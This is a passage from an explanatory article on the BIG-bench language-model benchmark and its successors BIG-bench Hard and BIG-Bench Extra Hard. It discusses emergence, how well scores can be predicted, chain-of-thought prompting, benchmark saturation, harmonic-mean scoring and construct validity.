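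To study a larger model without repeating its full training, Zhao and colleagues took the trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the data, one group of models scored near zero and the other scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level.

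A score near zero on a four-option test means the model failed to answer in the required format, so this experiment mostly shows chance variation in learning the format. BIG-bench's multiple choice grade avoids much of this problem by comparing the probabilities of the options. The addition results are more relevant to BIG-bench's arithmetic tasks.

### What would make an ability emergent

A sharp curve may not be the right evidence of emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that researchers studying language models use the word too loosely. In physics, a system shows emergence when one can predict its behaviour from a few new variables without tracking its parts. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules. Such a description does not require an abrupt change.

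They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change, like a phase transition, that calls for a new description.
- The model forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
- It finds a small set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", that captures regularities in its data.
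- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

A benchmark score can't establish any of the first four, because they concern what happens inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that fails completely until its programmer adds the last missing loop, and then works perfectly. Nobody would call that jump emergence. They conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

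This definition is much stricter than that of Wei and colleagues, and an ability can meet one and fail the other. It is also hard to apply to most BIG-bench tasks because nobody has looked for the mechanism behind them. Arithmetic is a partial exception. Berti and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024) found signs in models' internal states that they calculate digit by digit, apparently storing intermediate results there from around the tenth layer. Berti and colleagues add that researchers have yet to test most of Wei's 137 listed abilities in this way.

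It is also unclear which ability is emerging, because few-shot prompts include solved examples. Lu and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, tested models from four families on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception was the Hindu mythology task, which relies on memory. On the other tasks, a jump may reflect a growing ability to learn from examples in the prompt rather than a new skill for each task. This explanation applies best to the models of BIG-bench's time, since newer models can do far more without examples.

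### Predicting scores from other scores

BIG-bench's organisers wanted to extrapolate, and for that purpose whether a jump can be predicted matters more than whether it is "real". Ye and colleagues tested how predictable the benchmark's results are, using the 56,143 records they had gathered. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. They measured its success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

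When records were held out at random, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.95 and a typical error of about 5 percentage points. This test is easy because the network may have to predict a model's score with two examples after seeing its scores on the same task with one and three. Much of the variation also comes from some tasks being easier than others. A baseline that only added up a typical effect for each model and each task reached an $R^2$ of 0.71.

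In a harder test, the researchers held out the results of whole model families on whole groups of tasks. The network could still train on a family's results on other tasks and on other families' results on the same tasks. A developer who has run a new model on part of BIG-bench and wants to estimate its scores on the rest is in a similar position. $R^2$ fell to 0.86. Within a single task, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.62, so the network was better at predicting how hard a task was than at ranking models on it.

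Emergent tasks were almost as predictable as others, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.95 on the random split. Modified arithmetic, the standard example of a breakthrough, was among the five most predictable tasks. But the network's training data could already show the jump, in results from similar models or from the same model with a different number of examples. So this result does not contradict Wei and colleagues, whose claim was about extrapolating from smaller models. In harder tests, the network also predicted several jumps that never happened.

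Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is mostly interpolation. In an appendix, they tried the task the organisers intended, holding out every result for the largest model in a family.

| Withheld model | $R^2$ | Typical error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 13 points |
| Largest PaLM | 0.15 | 27 points |

For PaLM, the predictions were barely better than guessing the average. GPT-3 was easier to predict because the network's training data included models of similar size from other families, including BIG-G with 137 billion parameters. The largest PaLM had almost twice as many parameters as any other model in the data, and there were only two smaller PaLM models to learn from. When the researchers used a tenth of the withheld results to choose the network's settings, $R^2$ for PaLM rose to 0.57. A developer could get a sample of results like this by running a new model on a few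 tasks, but only after training the model.

These experiments are preliminary and use one kind of predictor, and a method designed for extrapolation might do better. Still, they come closer than anything else in the study to testing BIG-bench's original aim, and the method failed on the model that most resembled a truly new one.

### Other ways to forecast a jump

Accuracy closely followed perplexity on BIG-bench tasks, which makes a model's loss an obvious alternative to its size for predicting accuracy, but loss can also mislead. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 further on text in a new language, with some English mixed in for one copy. The copies reached almost the same perplexity in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In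 Basque, the accuracy of the copy that also saw English jumped by eight points early in training, while the other's never rose sharply. The copy trained without English had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which its perplexity did not reflect.

Wu and Lo (2024) looked for warning signs in the flat part of the curve. According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. These opposing trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both turned upwards. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions and combined them, which predicted the jump better than a single S-curve on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions. The method needs existing results to sort the questions, and they tested it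 mainly on multiple-choice tasks. It may not work for written answers, where a small model can fail every question and leave no trend to fit.

### How few tasks are enough

If some scores can predict others, developers need not run the whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues searched for better subsets than BIG-bench Lite by drawing 5,000 random sets of subtasks of each size and keeping the best. A set of eight subtasks was as informative as the 24 they used from BIG-bench Hard. The eight included four-digit multiplication, tracking the pieces in a chess game, physics questions and the past tense of regular verbs.

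Even 16 subtasks picked at random predicted a model's other BIG-bench scores as well as BIG-bench Hard did. Its creators had chosen its tasks for difficulty, not for prediction, and results on hard tasks are apparently a poor guide to results on easier ones. In one comparison, predictions based on BIG-bench Hard favoured a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters over a GPT-3 model. In the full set of scores, the GPT-3 model did better on 30 percent of subtasks, worse on 14 percent, and tied on the rest.

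Variety mattered. When the researchers grouped subtasks that their network treated as similar and took one from each group, the resulting sets did about as well as the best of the 5,000 random sets, or better. Because there were so few distinct model families, the exact choice of subtasks may not suit newer models, but the general advice to choose varied tasks is more likely to hold.

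## BIG-bench Hard, its saturation and its successor

Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-bench Hard, or BBH, in 2022, a few months after BIG-bench appeared, from tasks on which language models still did worse than people. BBH represents the full suite poorly, but it became a popular test in its own right, and researchers still use it in 2026.

### Choosing the 23 tasks

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* lists the filters used to select BBH's tasks from BIG-bench. The first filters removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human-rater baseline, and tasks that used any metric other than exact string match or multiple choice. This made BBH easy to score, but it probably also removed most of BIG-bench's games and conversations. The last filter removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

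The last filter compares models with people, so it doesn't necessarily pick the tasks with the lowest scores. It would keep a task on which the best model scored 80 percent and the average rater 81, but drop one on which the model scored 20 and the rater 19.

Some of the 23 tasks test language understanding, such as detecting sarcasm or working out a date from a description. Others are more like small computer programs, where the model has to evaluate a logical expression, for example, or track who holds which object after a series of swaps.

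Suzgun and colleagues took up to 250 questions from each of the 23 tasks. That would give at most 5,750, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* counts 6,511. The total is higher because two tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, each come in three versions with different numbers of objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) treats the versions as separate tasks and so counts 27. This affects the average, because each of those two tasks then has three times the weight of any other task.

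### Chain-of-thought prompting

The few-shot prompts in BIG-bench's original tests included example questions with only their final answers. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the reasoning that leads to each answer, so the model writes out its own reasoning before answering the new question.

One BBH task asks for the value of expressions such as "not ( ( not not True ) )". With an ordinary prompt, the model has to answer "True" or "False" immediately. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it can start inside the brackets and write that "not True" is False, so "not not True" is True. The outer "not" then makes the answer False. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. Writing down intermediate results lets it spread the work over many tokens and refer back to earlier steps.

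Suzgun and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM and two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex. Codex, which OpenAI had trained heavily on computer code, improved the most and had the highest average score. Its improvement came mainly from the algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks, the technique helped only a little and sometimes made the answers worse, perhaps because detecting sarcasm is harder to break into steps than evaluating a logical expression.

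The models had not beaten the average rater on any of the 23 tasks when they had to answer directly, so their low scores partly reflected the prompt. The same may be true of some flat curves in the original results. For example, Wei and colleagues found no model better than chance on multistep arithmetic, which is also in BBH. A flat curve on such a task shows that models of those sizes couldn't give the answer at once, but they might have reached it in several steps. Extrapolating from the old curves would have missed this improvement, which didn't require a larger model.

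It is less clear why the worked examples help. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* tested Codex on all of BBH with three kinds of prompt: answers only, valid reasoning, and deliberately invalid reasoning that still reached the right answer. One invalid example simplified "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. On average, valid reasoning worked best, but invalid reasoning worked almost as well and clearly better than answers alone.

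The researchers conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the improvement. That seems right for Codex, the only model they could afford to test. But they scored only the final answers, so Codex may have reasoned correctly after seeing bad examples. The invalid Boolean example also kept the correct rules about brackets and the order of operations, which may have helped. The experiment therefore shows little about whether Codex itself was reasoning.

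While preparing the invalid prompts, the researchers found that at least three of BBH's original chain-of-thought prompts contained errors. One changed −41 to −61 without explanation, then gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123. The BBH team confirmed the mistakes and accepted the corrections.

### How BBH became saturated

BBH was much easier for laboratories to run than BIG-bench's 204 tasks, which Anthropic had struggled to run. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, included BBH and eventually covered 4,576 models.

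The leaderboard's BBH scores aren't comparable with those that most developers publish. Its software compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a model can't write out its reasoning first. It also rescales accuracy on each task so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

On a task with two options, an accuracy of 75 percent becomes a score of 50. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) gives the official score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, as 34.89. A reader who took this for ordinary accuracy would greatly underestimate the model.

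Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest accuracy, 93.1 percent, of the 21 models in LLM Stats' online ranking *BIG-Bench Hard*. Anthropic released that model in 2024, so BBH went from tasks that no model did well on to a nearly solved test in about two years. All 21 results come from the models' developers. The average is 71.2 percent, so BBH still left room for weaker models to improve.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it can hardly distinguish between them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a typical life cycle in which scores on a new benchmark start below 50 percent, rise, and level off, often at 90 to 95 percent. Researchers then blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark.

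To find out how far faulty questions explain models' errors, Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from 15 benchmarks. These included 200 questions from each of three BIG-bench tasks that are also in BBH: object counting, logical deduction and navigate. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand those that at least one model got wrong. Nine of the 600 questions were badly written, all in the same task, and none had a wrong answer in the key. In some reading tests, they found problems with up to 30 percent of the questions.

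This is a minimum, because the method misses a faulty question if every model gives the expected answer. The three tasks also have clear rules, and faulty questions are probably more common in tasks about sarcasm or film recommendations. Even so, a 1.5 percent rate of faulty questions is too low to explain most of the 6.9 percent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, unless the other 20 tasks are much worse. Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models made real mistakes, including elementary ones, on most of the benchmarks they cleaned up, so a saturated test can still show where models are unreliable once the bad questions are removed.

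### What was wrong with the questions

Kazemi and colleagues (2025), who built a successor called *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, had other complaints about BBH. Eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses on those and gets everything else wrong still averages 17 percent. The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters, so they hardly test reasoning over long texts.

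Some tasks have shortcuts. The geometric shapes task gives the model a piece of drawing code and asks which shape it produces. Three line commands mean a triangle, so a model can often answer by counting commands, without working out where the lines go. This makes the task a weaker test of spatial reasoning, even if every answer in the key is correct.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues created the successor, BBEH, by replacing each BBH task with a new one that tests a similar skill. They made each task harder until two reference models both scored below 70 percent on it. The new tasks include following longer chains of deduction, tracking objects and time through long texts, and learning new rules from examples. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), 22 tasks have 200 questions each and one has 120, for a total of 4,520.

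This selection partly explains the low scores at launch, as it did for BIG-bench itself. But the best general-purpose model scored far below the 70 percent limit, so the new tasks were much harder than the procedure required.

BBEH's main score is a harmonic mean. For accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on $n$ tasks, this is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/a_i}.$$

A model that scores 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a harmonic mean of 18 percent, so it can't make up for a missing skill by excelling at another. A single score of zero would reduce the harmonic mean to zero, so BBEH uses a slightly adjusted version.

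The drawback of the harmonic mean is that the worst task can dominate it. Suppose a model gets 75 percent on 22 tasks and 5 percent on the last one. Its ordinary average is 72 percent and its harmonic mean about 47. Ten more correct answers on the worst task, which has 200 questions, would raise the harmonic mean to 58 but hardly change the ordinary average. Small differences in harmonic means are therefore weak evidence that one model reasons better than another.

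When BIG-Bench Extra Hard launched, the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8 percent and the best reasoning model 44.8 percent. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The version of *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics instead gives ordinary averages, which are considerably higher.

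| Model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best general-purpose model at launch | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| Best reasoning model at launch | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% |

The last two rows come from *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, which also shows how much a score can depend on the form of the answer. The scoring program couldn't find a final answer in 58.3 percent of GPT-OSS's outputs and counted these as wrong. GPT-OSS was right in about 46 percent of the rest, but that figure probably overstates its ability, because it may have failed to finish the hardest questions. Llama's result is easier to interpret, since the program found an answer in all but 4.3 percent of its outputs, and most of the answers it found were wrong.

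### How hard BBEH still is

Models have improved quickly on BBEH. Google DeepMind reports a score of 74.4 percent for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The 12-billion-parameter version scores 53.0 percent, about the same as the best reasoning model scored when BBEH launched.

These scores are almost certainly ordinary averages. Google's table gives 19.3 percent for the older Gemma 3, which matches its ordinary average in Kazemi and colleagues' results, not its harmonic mean of 4.9. Gemma 4's 74.4 percent should therefore be compared with the ordinary average of 54.2, not the harmonic mean of 44.8. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* is misleading because it lists Gemma 4's score next to the harmonic means from the launch.

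Google also tested Gemma 3 without extended reasoning, whereas Gemma 4 can reason at length before answering. Some of the 55-point difference between the two generations may therefore come from how the models answered, as with the first chain-of-thought results on BBH.

Gemma 4 leads LLM Stats' ranking, but the ranking covers only nine models, and two smaller versions of Gemma 4 rank second and third. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than Gemma 4, so its score is best treated as a lower bound on what AI can do on BBEH. *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of how to estimate the uncertainty of language models, still puts strong models at about 50 percent, which was fair for the best models when BBEH launched but is now out of date.

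BBEH may soon be saturated too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models now take only months to saturate tests meant to challenge them for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

### How researchers use the two tests in 2026

BIG-bench has influenced later tests most clearly by supplying questions for them. Vendrow and colleagues included the three tasks they had cleaned up in a new set of reliability tests. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other programs could tell from a model's reasoning or internal states if its answer was correct. About an eighth of its test data, 6,509 questions, came from BBH. Even the best method was only moderately successful across all the data. The study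 needed questions that its six reasoning models, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, sometimes got wrong, so it didn't matter that larger models could solve nearly all of BBH.

*Don't Train It, Write It* uses BBH for a similar reason. It examines whether an AI agent can write new abilities directly into the parameters of small language models. It tests this on six BBH subtasks, including three versions of tracking shuffled objects, because the answers are easy to check and models with about a billion parameters often fail. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) still includes BBH in its catalogue of benchmarks.

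BBEH can help detect unwanted side effects of training. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to specialise in chemistry, physics or translation between English and less common languages. They used BBEH, two mathematics tests and two coding tests to check how this affected its other abilities. When they retrained all the model's parameters on translation, its average on these five tests fell from 42 to 7. A benchmark used for this purpose doesn't have to be too hard for the best models, as long as it covers skills unrelated to the new training.

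### What BBH scores measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. BBH supposedly measures reasoning, but a high score could also reflect something else. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns investigated this using the leaderboard's results for 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks.

Models that did well on one task usually did well on others. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 between judging sentences about sports and working out who is lying.

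Kearns then used factor analysis, which psychologists also apply to intelligence tests, to look for a few hidden abilities, or factors, that could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. The standard version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the factors explained. This factor rose with the number of parameters, and Kearns concludes that it is mainly a proxy for model size, though it could also be read as general reasoning ability.

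Kearns's alternative includes size explicitly and assumes that scores follow an S-curve as ability increases. It attributes most of the variation to three factors. One is strongest on counting and simple parsing, another on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on keeping track of events over several steps.

The evidence that the dominant factor was really size is weaker than Kearns suggests. Size explained less than half of the variation in that factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks have a good deal in common besides size. A version with the S-curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, so the S-curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

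Another experiment is closer to BIG-bench's original aim of extrapolation. Kearns withheld one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the withheld task to predict the highest 20 percent. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for Kearns's method and 1.47 for an existing method that also used scores on other tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant. Predicting from model size alone gave a much larger error of 3.56. At least among models on this leaderboard, a model's scores on other BBH tasks therefore predict its score on a new task better than its number of parameters does.

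Kearns acknowledges that BBH's tasks are contrived and that multiple-choice results may not apply to open-ended questions. The third factor, which Kearns found mostly in the largest models, is also hard to interpret because the leaderboard's format didn't let models write down intermediate steps. The factor may largely reflect how many swaps or events a model can follow without writing them down, and a smaller model that could write them down might do just as well.
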